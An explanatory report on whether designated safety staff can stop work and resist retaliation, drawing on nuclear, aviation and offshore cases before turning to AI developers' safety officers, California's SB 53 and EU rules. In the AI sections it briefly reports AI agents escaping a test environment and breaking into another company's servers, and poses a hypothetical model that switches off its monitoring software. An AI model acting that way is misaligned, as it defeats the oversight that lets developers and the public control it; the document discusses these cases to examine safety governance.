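In 1984, a quality control inspector at the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas lost his case partly because he had reported problems inside the company, as his job required, but had not contacted the government. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, a federal appeals court held that the nuclear statute didn't protect him. Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion that year in *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems*, reasoning that quality inspectors are essential to the regulator's own work. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by amending the statute to protect reports to an employer.

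The argument still works under other laws. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties, as Badesha explains. If a public hospital disciplines its radiation safety officer for a routine safety report, she therefore can't rely on that right and needs a statute that protects such reports.

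Private companies have used a similar defence under the False Claims Act. Julie Reed was a senior quality control analyst at KeyPoint, which conducted background checks for the federal government. She reported that investigators were breaking the rules, and the company later dismissed her. In 2019, a federal appeals court rejected her retaliation claim because reporting such violations was part of her job, and she had not done enough beyond that to alert the company that she was trying to stop fraud on the government.

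This is partly reasonable, since a compliance analyst may report hundreds of errors a year and her employer can't be expected to treat each one as an accusation of fraud. But a designated safety person should not have to break the chain of command to gain protection. As under the nuclear statute, she is safer if she names the legal violation in writing. Legislators can also rule out the argument when they draft the law. The 2010 offshore bill would have protected workers who reported violations "in the ordinary course" of their duties, which would have covered the monthly inspections that English carried out.

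## Why did protection fail where it existed?

American reactor operators have most of the protections that offshore workers lack, including inspectors on site and a statute against retaliation. Yet in November 2015, operators at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee carried out a start-up step that none of them thought was a good idea.

Protection also failed at a nuclear waste plant at Hanford in Washington State, at Alaska Airlines, and on two oil platforms connected to Piper Alpha. In all four cases, somebody had a power or a legal protection on paper, but the reasons it failed were different.

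### The start-up at Watts Bar

Watts Bar belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government. As the reactor starts up, its cooling water heats and expands, raising the level in a tank called the pressurizer. A drain line called normal letdown removes the surplus. On 11 November 2015, normal letdown was out of service while workers repaired a valve.

Two other drains were still open. To continue the start-up, the crew had to close the one through the residual heat removal system, which would leave only a backup called excess letdown. The night shift had held the start-up at an earlier stage because of the repair.

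The day shift came under pressure to keep to the schedule, according to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2020), a letter of preliminary findings. The operations director told the shift manager, the licensed senior operator in charge of the crew, that he wanted the drain closed as soon as possible. The shift manager replied that he didn't want to close it until normal letdown was working again, but he gave in when the director challenged him.

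Over the next 80 minutes, the water level rose from about 45 percent to 79 percent. The crew regained control by reopening the drain just before the water reached the alarm level. The NRC later concluded that the day's violations had no actual consequences but could have had significant ones in different circumstances.

The shift manager had the power to wait. Under the plant's procedure, operators had to "stop when unsure" and could not let production or cost override safety. Nobody on the crew had ever heated the reactor on excess letdown or trained for it. The operations director, who had worked on 15 outages, later admitted that he had never seen it done either and that waiting would have delayed the plant by no more than six hours. A six-hour delay at the 1,000-megawatt reactor in the earlier example would lose $240,000 of revenue.

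Under the written procedure, uncertainty was a reason to stop, but senior managers had reversed this rule in practice. Numerous operators told investigators that they had to show that a planned step was prohibited or unsafe before they could stop or delay it, according to the NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority* (2020). The crew doubted that excess letdown would work, but they had no experience with it and could not prove that it would fail, so under the managers' rule they had to carry on.

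Two days earlier, another manager had bypassed a different step. The crew was supposed to heat the cooling water to at least 135°F before continuing, but the water was at about 111°F. The manager had the word "raise" changed to "initiate", so that the crew only had to begin heating the water. He classed this as a minor edit, then served as the independent reviewer of his own change and gave it final approval. In its *Evaluation of Violations After TVA Response*, the NRC concluded that this broke TVA's rules but that it lacked the evidence to call the violation deliberate.

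### Why the pressure left so little trace

The control room logs for 11 November contained no record that the crew had lost control of the water level or of how they had regained it. That afternoon, the shift manager sent his colleagues an email that began "Never let anyone talk you into" closing the drain without normal letdown. But when NRC investigators interviewed him in December, he said that nobody had raised concerns and nobody outside the control room had influenced the decision.

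His emails before and after the interview contradicted this. According to the NRC, he wrote that he had been talked into going ahead, that senior management had really made the decision, and that he had not told the NRC this.

The NRC doesn't explain why the shift manager gave investigators a different account, but he had a reason to hide the pressure. The NRC could take away his licence, and to describe the pressure honestly he would have had to admit that he had gone ahead while unsure. Personal liability can help an operator refuse pressure, but it can also deter an operator who gives in from telling investigators, who then lose their best witness.

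According to the NRC's preliminary findings, a draft of TVA's own review blamed both the control room and the outage control centre, which managed the schedule, but the final version left out the findings against the outage centre. The NRC did not include this omission among the violations it eventually cited.

### The order that TVA didn't carry out

TVA was already under an order about retaliation. In 2009, NRC investigators concluded that two people at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had suffered retaliation. One was a contractor who had questioned his manager's independence, and the other a mechanic who had questioned whether TVA was following its fitness-for-duty rules. TVA agreed to make changes at all its nuclear plants, and in return the NRC issued no violation notice or fine, according to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2009).

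TVA had by then put up posters and handed out pens with the message "Speak Up For Safety". The order required TVA to check, before dismissing or disciplining anyone at a nuclear plant, whether the decision was lawful and whether it might frighten other employees, even if it was justified. This check was more useful than the posters and pens because it could have prevented a wrongful dismissal, which reinstatement and compensation could not.

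Watts Bar failed to carry out the check between November 2014 and August 2016, a period that includes the start-up. A vice president or a deputy was supposed to complete a form for each case, but according to the NRC's *Confirmatory Order*, nobody did so for multiple cases. *TVA Nuclear's Process for Addressing Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2009 Confirmatory Order*, a review by TVA's inspector general, found that TVA had made nobody accountable for continuing to carry out the 2009 order.

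In January 2016, the inspector general received a complaint about a hostile working environment in the operations department and passed information to the NRC. In March, the NRC told TVA that the department had a chilled work environment. Operators feared retaliation, and people outside the control room had unduly influenced them, according to the NRC's *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016). The NRC had not identified any serious safety violations at that point.

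TVA accepted that the environment was chilled and that its managers had helped to create it. But the inspector general's consultants, who reviewed more than 400 interviews, thought TVA had blamed poor communication for what was really intimidation by managers. TVA questioned the consultants' methods and said much of their information was out of date. According to TVA OIG's *Request for Final Action* (2017), TVA also indicated to the NRC in April 2016 that it had finished evaluating how well the 2009 order was working, when it had not.

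The NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other American plant. Sixteen came in the last four months, after TVA had started making changes, though the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the plant was getting worse.

The NRC issued a second order in July 2017 because TVA had violated the first, from 2009. Both sides agreed that the violation was significant, but the NRC again imposed no fine (NRC, 2017). The new order required TVA to have a board led by a vice president review proposed suspensions and dismissals, and to hire outside auditors to check the process for three years. The audits addressed the main weakness of the 2009 order, which was that nobody had noticed when TVA stopped following it.

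### What the NRC fined TVA for

In November 2020, five years after the start-up, the NRC proposed fines of $903,471 against TVA. It also cited two managers and a plant operator, according to an NRC press release. TVA disputed most of the fines. In July 2021, the agency reduced the total to $303,471, according to its *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021).

| Violation | Fine proposed in 2020 | Fine in 2021 |
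|---|---|---|
| Going ahead despite uncertainty | None | None |
| Reopening the drain without following the procedure, and leaving the events out of the logs | $300,000 | None |
| The shift manager's inaccurate account to investigators | $303,471 | $303,471 |
| Changing a start-up step as a "minor edit" | $300,000 | None |

The only fine left was for what the shift manager told investigators about the pressure. TVA had argued that "stop when unsure" was an aspiration the NRC could not enforce. The NRC disagreed and upheld the violation for letting the schedule override safety, but it imposed no fine for that violation because it was not wilful and TVA had taken corrective action.

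TVA did face other consequences. It had to respond to years of inspections and carry out the 2017 order, and by April 2016 Watts Bar had a new site vice president. But a manager at another plant who read only the table might conclude that misleading the NRC was the expensive mistake.

### The retaliation findings that the NRC withdrew

The NRC brought a separate case over TVA's treatment of two other employees, who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. In August 2020, it announced a fine of $606,942, barred a vice president from nuclear work for five years and sent a violation notice to another manager, according to an NRC press release. TVA and both managers contested the findings.

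The dispute began in March 2018, when one of the managers filed an internal complaint and TVA investigated it. The NRC treated both the complaint and the investigation as retaliation. TVA objected that companies would have to choose between tolerating bad behaviour and risking a fine for investigating it. The objection is reasonable, because someone who raises safety concerns can also mistreat colleagues, and a company needs some way to find out.

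TVA dismissed one of the two employees. A report by its lawyers had described her as "disrespectful" towards the manager. According to Nuclear Employer Alert, a law firm's newsletter, the report's examples of disrespect were the concerns she had raised about a chilled work environment and reprisals. The vice president replied that he had consulted TVA's lawyers and human resources department and had acted openly and in good faith.

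A licensing board, the panel of judges that hears challenges to NRC decisions, voted two to one to stop his ban from taking effect immediately. The majority said NRC staff had not presented adequate evidence that he knowingly dismissed her for raising concerns. The dissenting judge thought it was enough that he understood, or should have understood, his duty to follow the law, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*.

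In 2021, NRC staff withdrew their findings of deliberate misconduct and the related actions against two individuals, according to the NRC's *Rescission of Escalated Enforcement Action*. That November, a licensing board dismissed three of the four violations against TVA and part of the fourth without a full hearing, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021). The NRC then dropped the rest of the case and the fine, according to *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA* by Pillsbury, TVA's law firm.

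Retaliation was not proven in this case, which shows that even a regulator with its own investigators can struggle to establish why managers dismissed someone.

### Two managers at Hanford

Hanford made plutonium for American nuclear weapons and was left with about 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks. The Department of Energy hired Bechtel to build a plant that would turn the waste into glass, and URS was Bechtel's main subcontractor.

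Walter Tamosaitis managed research and technology on the project for URS. He led a study of whether the plant could keep the waste properly mixed. If heavy particles settled in a vessel, they could trap explosive hydrogen, or enough plutonium might collect to start a nuclear chain reaction. Tamosaitis could recommend changes to the design but had no power to stop it.

Bechtel wanted to close the mixing question by the end of June 2010, and a fee reported at $6 million depended on meeting the deadline. Tamosaitis presented a list of about 50 unresolved concerns. On 1 July, Bechtel's project director emailed his counterpart at URS that "Walt is killing us" and asked URS to move Tamosaitis. URS took him off the project the next day and later gave him a basement office and little work.

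URS denied retaliation. It said that his work on mixing was ending anyway, and that Bechtel had asked for his removal because of an email he had sent to outside consultants.

He filed a complaint under the nuclear statute and, after a year without a final decision, took it to federal court. A judge ruled against him without a trial, but in 2014 the federal appeals court for the western states revived his claim against URS and ruled that he was entitled to a jury trial. By then, URS had laid him off. In August 2015, five years after his removal from the project, he settled for $4.1 million. URS still denied retaliating. He had also sued Bechtel in state court and lost.

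His concerns about the plant were serious. In 2012, the Department of Energy halted construction of the part of the plant where mixing mattered most, because of unresolved technical problems. The halt doesn't prove why URS removed him, but the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that advises the department, had concluded in 2011 that his removal sent other employees a strong message not to question the project's decisions.

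Donna Busche was closer to being a designated safety person. She was the URS manager responsible for environmental and nuclear safety at the plant. Her department worked on the safety basis, the analysis a contractor must submit to the Department of Energy to show that a nuclear facility can operate safely. In October 2010, she testified at a public hearing of the safety board. She alleged that managers then turned against her, and she filed a retaliation complaint in 2011 and a lawsuit in 2013.

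URS dismissed her in February 2014, while the lawsuit was pending, saying the reason was her conduct, not her safety concerns. The Department of Energy's inspector general investigated the dismissal but could not reach a conclusion because the two contractors withheld thousands of documents that they said were legally privileged. If a federal inspector general can't get such documents, a dismissed safety manager is likely to have trouble getting them too.

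In 2016, Bechtel and URS's new owner agreed to pay $125 million to settle claims that they had charged the government for substandard work and used public money for lobbying. Busche, Tamosaitis and a former Department of Energy engineer had brought the case under the False Claims Act. Like Cheryl Eckard's award in the GlaxoSmithKline case, the settlement was about fraud, and it didn't establish why Busche or Tamosaitis had lost their jobs.

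### The second measurement at Alaska Airlines

In September 1997, mechanics at Alaska Airlines' maintenance base in Oakland, California, inspected an MD-83 airliner's jackscrew for wear during a major check. The jackscrew is a large screw that turns inside a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. As the nut's threads wear down, the screw has more room to move. The mechanics measured this movement at 0.040 inches, the maximum allowed.

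The lead mechanic, John Liotine, wrote a work card calling for a new nut. This gave him some power, because the airline couldn't return the aircraft to service until somebody had dealt with the card, but someone other than Liotine could do that. Three days later, another shift measured the movement again and got 0.033 inches. They repeated the test five times with the same result and released the aircraft with the old nut.

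On 31 January 2000, the nut's threads failed in flight. The pilots lost control, and Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, concluded that the threads had worn away because the airline had not lubricated the jackscrew enough. It also blamed the long intervals between lubrications and inspections, which the FAA had approved, and a design with no backup if the threads failed. The airline had been using a measuring fixture that didn't meet the manufacturer's specifications, but the Board could not determine whether this had made the last measurement wrong. It also did not establish that a manager had pressed the second shift to keep the old nut.

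A new nut might not have prevented the crash. The Board estimated that the threads wore by at least 0.012 inches per 1,000 flight hours, about 12 times the expected rate. At that rate, a new nut would have worn by more than 0.1 inches over the roughly 8,900 hours the aircraft flew after the check, also well past the limit. But it would have started with more thread and might have lasted until the next inspection, due about two months after the crash.

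The law gave Liotine little protection. In 1998, he told the FAA that supervisors in Oakland were approving work that nobody had done or that they had no authority to approve. He also secretly recorded his supervisors for federal investigators. The airline put him on paid leave in August 1999, eight months before Congress passed the aviation whistleblower statute in April 2000. He sued the airline for libel instead, and in December 2001 he settled for about $500,000 and resigned. Around the same time, prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges against the airline.

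### The platforms that kept pumping

When Piper Alpha exploded on the evening of 6 July 1988, two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, were sending oil into the same pipeline system. As long as they kept pumping, the system stayed under pressure, and oil could flow back towards the damaged pipes on Piper and feed the fire.

Under a British law of 1971, each platform had an offshore installation manager who was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the managers on Claymore and Tartan had the authority to stop production, although popular accounts often say they needed permission from shore.

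Claymore nevertheless kept producing oil for about an hour after the first explosion. Its manager knew that Piper was on fire, and a senior colleague urged him more than once to shut down. Cullen concluded that the manager had been reluctant to take responsibility for stopping production. Tartan also kept pumping after the explosion. Cullen found that both managers should have stopped sooner and that neither was prepared for an emergency on a connected platform.

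Nobody knows how many of the 167 people who died would have survived if the shutdown had come earlier. The gas pipeline between Tartan and Piper burst only about 20 minutes after the first explosion, and it contained so much gas that closing a valve on Tartan could not have emptied it in time.

Protection against retaliation played no obvious part in the managers' decisions, so a stronger law against dismissal might have changed nothing. A standing instruction to shut down whenever a connected platform reported a major fire would have been more useful, because neither manager would have had to decide, with little information, whether the fire was bad enough to justify the cost of shutting down.

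### Comparing the failures

| Cause | Cases that support it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure leaves no record | Watts Bar | Strong: the logs omit the event, and the shift manager contradicted himself |
| A second person approves | Alaska Airlines | Strong that it happened; unclear whether the second measurement was wrong |
| The employer gives another reason for the dismissal | Busche at Hanford; TVA's retaliation case | Disputed in both, and the NRC withdrew its findings against TVA |
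| The remedy arrives years later | Tamosaitis at Hanford; the Watts Bar fines | Strong |
| Work continues unless someone justifies stopping | Piper Alpha; Watts Bar | Strong |

A default in favour of operation helps to explain why so little pressure is recorded. At Watts Bar, the operations director only had to challenge the shift manager, without threatening anyone, because the shift manager already believed, or at least had good reason to believe, that he needed proof before he could delay the schedule. On Claymore, no one had to press the manager to keep producing, because production would continue until he ordered it to stop.

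A written record helps only if somebody writes it during the dispute. At Hanford, Bechtel's email was useful evidence because its author did not know a court would read it. At Watts Bar, the most candid emails came after the event, from a man who had already given in. If the control room had been required to log every licensed operator's objection when it was made, and the name of whoever overruled it, the NRC could have learned about the dispute from the log. Operators could still leave out an objection, as the crew left out the rising water level, but several people would have to take part in the omission.

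The second measurement at Alaska Airlines is a different problem because it may have been right. Liotine's measurement was at the limit, not above it, and a ban on retesting parts would ground many sound aircraft. The airline could instead have asked the two shifts to measure the part together, or required the second to explain why its result differed from the first. Either would have cost little compared with a new nut, and a disagreement might have led someone to examine the measuring fixture.

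Better employment law would mainly have helped the people at Hanford. Tamosaitis won a large settlement, but it took five years, and in that time his colleagues could see that he had lost his job and the project had carried on. A quick ruling might have helped them more than a bigger payment to him. Even a quick ruling might have come too late to affect the mixing problem, since Bechtel's deadline was the end of June and URS removed him on 2 July.

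This section covers cases where protection failed, so they are a poor guide to how often it works. Suppose managers override safety staff ten times a year. If safety staff refuse 20 times a year, protection fails half the time, but if they refuse 2,000 times, it fails only one time in 200. Investigators would see the same ten failures either way. Even in the FAA's 2020 cases, the public knows about the Boeing unit members who did their duty only because the agency took action against the company.

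Most successful refusals probably leave little evidence. The night shift at Watts Bar waited for the valve repair, and it seems that nobody was punished and nothing went wrong. Their decision is on record only because the day shift went ahead without waiting.

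## What authority and protection do safety staff at AI developers have now?

Companies that train the most capable AI models have no equivalent of the QP. Neither California nor the EU requires a named person to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so a developer doesn't break the law merely by overruling its safety staff. Some developers have voluntarily created senior safety roles, but the people in them mostly have only the authority that company policy gives them, and the company can change that policy.

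Most other safety staff can only advise, like Ed Pierson at Boeing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this account is right, the employees heard the same argument as a QP with a late batch, but unlike a QP, they couldn't block the release by withholding a certificate.

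### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a post similar to that of a designated safety person. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to this officer.

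Under the version in force in 2025, the officer approved decisions to train or release models, checked major contracts against the policy and monitored whether safety work had enough resources. The officer also had to tell the board promptly about any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophic harm. When a model might have reached a dangerous level of capability, the chief executive and the officer made the final decision together and had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of the company's directors.

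The policy required the officer's agreement for a release but didn't specify what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. An officer who refused would have had to rely on the board, which could also change the policy. The policy also didn't restrict who could remove the officer or for what reason. Employees in California generally work "at will", so the company can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid.

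In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee and doesn't need permission to speak to the board. But a chief science officer helps lead the research that produces the models, so he would be judging work he was partly responsible for. The French responsible pharmacist has a similar conflict.

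Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions relied on if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model crossed a set capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that these levels proved far more ambiguous than the company expected. Some models had clearly approached a level, but the available tests couldn't establish whether they had passed it. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are public but not binding.

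The change can make it harder for a safety officer to refuse a release. A reactor operator whose repair time has run out can point to the expired limit, and an AI safety officer could once hope to point to a crossed threshold. Under a vaguer standard, the officer has to argue that the risk is too high, which a chief executive can dispute. But Anthropic had a real problem with thresholds, which are also of little help to the officer if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed them.

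In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic clarified that it may pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even when the policy doesn't require it. The decision belongs to the company, so an officer who wants a pause still has to persuade its leaders.

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and, in some circumstances, must have outside experts review it. The reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and must have no major conflicts of interest. They could expose a decision to overrule the officer, but they can't stop a release. When the policy came out, Anthropic said its models did not yet require such a review.

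In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and preventing retaliation, which it updated in March 2026. It covers employees and board members who report suspected breaches. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, says the policy is not a complete whistleblowing policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it hadn't made public at the time.

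Staff can take a complaint about the officer to the board instead. This improves on Boeing's system, in which managers might have to investigate reports from their own chain of command. Anonymity still does little to protect an employee who was the only person to see a test result. The ban on retaliation is a promise by the company, so an employee dismissed in breach of it would have to show that the promise was legally binding or find a statute that covers the report.

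### OpenAI's committees

OpenAI assigns safety work to committees instead of a single officer. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can accept or reject their recommendations. The group therefore cannot overrule the executives it advises, and those executives can replace its members.

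OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which consists of directors, can require safety measures, including halting a release. OpenAI made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it reorganised its business in October 2025. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the non-profit that controls OpenAI but not on the board of the company.

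This is real authority to stop a release, and because OpenAI made the commitments to two states, its executives can't simply drop them when a launch is late. But the directors don't work in the laboratory, so they can stop a dangerous release only if someone tells them about the danger. That person is usually an employee whose pay and job depend on managers below the committee. If the two employees who warned about monitoring spoke only to executives, as the letter describes, the committee may never have heard the warning.

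### What the written frameworks contain

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. One criterion was whether the company designates people who can advise and challenge management on decisions involving risk.

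Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored 52 percent, so the low scores don't simply reflect a few careless companies. The researchers graded only the documents, so a company could score well even if its executives ignored the safety officer it described, or badly because it hadn't written down what a respected officer does. The study also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

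### California's protection for reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has protected some safety staff since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

The Act protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Act probably covers a researcher who tests models for deception, but probably not a billing engineer who opens the same test results, or a self-employed contractor.

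A covered employee can report two kinds of problem. The first is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the Act limits to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack by a model that would cause $200 million in damage and hurt nobody falls below this threshold.

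The other is a violation of the Act itself, which can be much less serious. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it skips a test that its framework requires, an employee can report this without proving that the omission could cause deaths.

Anthropic says its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary and that it uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements. An employee who reports a breach of the framework can rely on SB 53 for protection, but one who reports a breach of only the voluntary policy may have to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate.

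SB 53 also protects an employee's report only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list journalists or outside safety organisations. The company can't use a contract to prevent a protected report. This matters because, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

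The larger developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee who reported monthly updates on the investigation and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If a company follows these rules, a warning about monitoring should reach the board within three months, but a model can go from its last test to its release in much less time.

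### What an employee can win

Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue without first complaining to an agency. The law uses the contributing-factor test, with the same burdens of proof as the aviation and nuclear statutes. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

She can also ask the court for a temporary order if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. This might return her to work before trial, as OSHA's early reinstatement orders do in aviation. Unlike a British employee seeking interim relief, she doesn't have to apply within a week. But she needs a lawyer who can prepare the application quickly, and a judge may hesitate to restore access to secret research for someone the company accuses of leaking it.

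Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its publication and reporting duties, or for failing to follow its own framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. These fines don't apply to retaliation. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the FAA's ban on interference, so a manager who threatens an evaluator but doesn't carry out the threat has probably not violated it.

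The courts have had little time to interpret these rules. In June 2026, a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in a California state court. He claimed that the company had dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Many concerns about a chatbot would fall well short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so other California employment laws may matter more in such cases. From 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised yearly figures on reports by covered employees, which should show whether anyone uses the new channel.

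### A report is safer than a refusal

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at a large California developer must sign the report on a model's final safety test. In several runs, the model switched off the software that was monitoring it. Her manager wants her signature by Thursday because the launch is on Friday.

SB 53 probably protects an email from her to her manager explaining why this could lead to a catastrophe. It doesn't protect her for just leaving the report unsigned, because it covers disclosures, not refusals.

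An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, may protect her. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break the law. If the company's published framework requires it to resolve such test results before release, releasing the model on Friday would violate the framework and therefore SB 53. She would then have a good argument that section 1102.5 protects her refusal. If the framework lets executives accept the risk, the release may be lawful and her refusal unprotected, even if she is right about the danger.

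New York offers more protection here, through its Labor Law rather than its AI law, the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes safety and reporting duties on frontier developers but has no retaliation provision like SB 53's. Section 740 of the Labor Law protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that she reasonably believes is unlawful or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The evaluator could therefore have a claim in New York even if the release broke no rule. Section 740 also applies whether or not raising the problem was part of her job.

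The Illinois Whistleblower Act, whose stronger protections took effect in 2025, is closer to California's general law in how it treats refusals. It protects an employee who reports a violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it protects one who refuses to take part in an activity only if they believe in good faith that doing so would break the law.

| Law | Reports it protects | Does it protect a refusal? |
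|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act | No |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Violations of law | Yes, if taking part would break the law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Violations of law or a substantial and specific public danger | Yes, in either case |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Violations of law or a substantial and specific public danger | Yes, if she believes that taking part would break the law |
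| EU whistleblowing directive | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Not expressly |

The evaluator is safest if she puts her reasons in an email before refusing to sign, and names the part of the framework that the release would breach. Even then, none of these laws requires the company to delay the launch. Her manager can ask a colleague to sign, or release the model without a signature if company policy allows it.

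### The EU's rules on responsibility

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than American law in dividing responsibility inside a company. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter asks developers to separate several jobs. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how those risks are managed, and must not also run research or product development. A board committee or an independent body oversees the whole system, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that it works. A company that does this is presumed to have met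 the requirement to define responsibilities clearly.

American nuclear law has a similar rule, which requires quality assurance staff to be independent from cost and schedule. A chief science officer who ran research would not qualify as the independent executive, even if he held the main safety post, so the company would need to appoint someone else. Under the chapter, companies should also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work. But the chapter doesn't give the independent executive a veto or restrict that person's dismissal.

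The chapter's examples of a healthy risk culture include giving staff who assess risks enough independence, letting people challenge decisions, and surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks from a model. The chapter defines retaliation broadly enough to include a bad performance review or a hostile workplace. Because these are examples of good practice, an employee can't sue a company for ignoring one.

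She may be able to use the EU's whistleblowing directive instead. Since 2 August 2026, it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Once she shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation. This is easier for her than the contributing-factor test, because she doesn't have to link the report to the dismissal herself. The European AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

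This protection depends on where the employee works. The directive applies through the national laws of EU countries, so a safety researcher in Dublin can use it against her employer. A colleague in San Francisco can send the AI Office the same evidence, but if the company dismisses her, she will probably have to rely on California law. Many of the people who decide whether a frontier model is safe work in California, and others work in London, which is also outside the EU.

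### Talking to outside evaluators

AI developers have no resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The closest equivalent is outside evaluators whom the companies invite in. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, would have "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as model design. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes both arrangements.

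Employees can more easily approach an evaluator their employer has brought in to work on site, such as METR, than an attorney general. But METR is not a government authority and can't order a developer to do anything, and SB 53 doesn't list it among the people to whom an employee can safely report. A researcher who takes a concern to METR may therefore have less protection than if she had written to the state.

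### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to the NPR report *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). No law required OpenAI to appoint them and they had no veto, so they were not designated safety persons. But a safety officer dismissed by OpenAI would depend on much the same laws for protection.

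All three had campaigned to keep the reasoning of AI models visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers can read it to see what a model is doing. In 2025, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, that argued for preserving this ability. By August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide the reasoning. Balesni told the Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said he had shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

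Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the attack, said he had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, had wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property.

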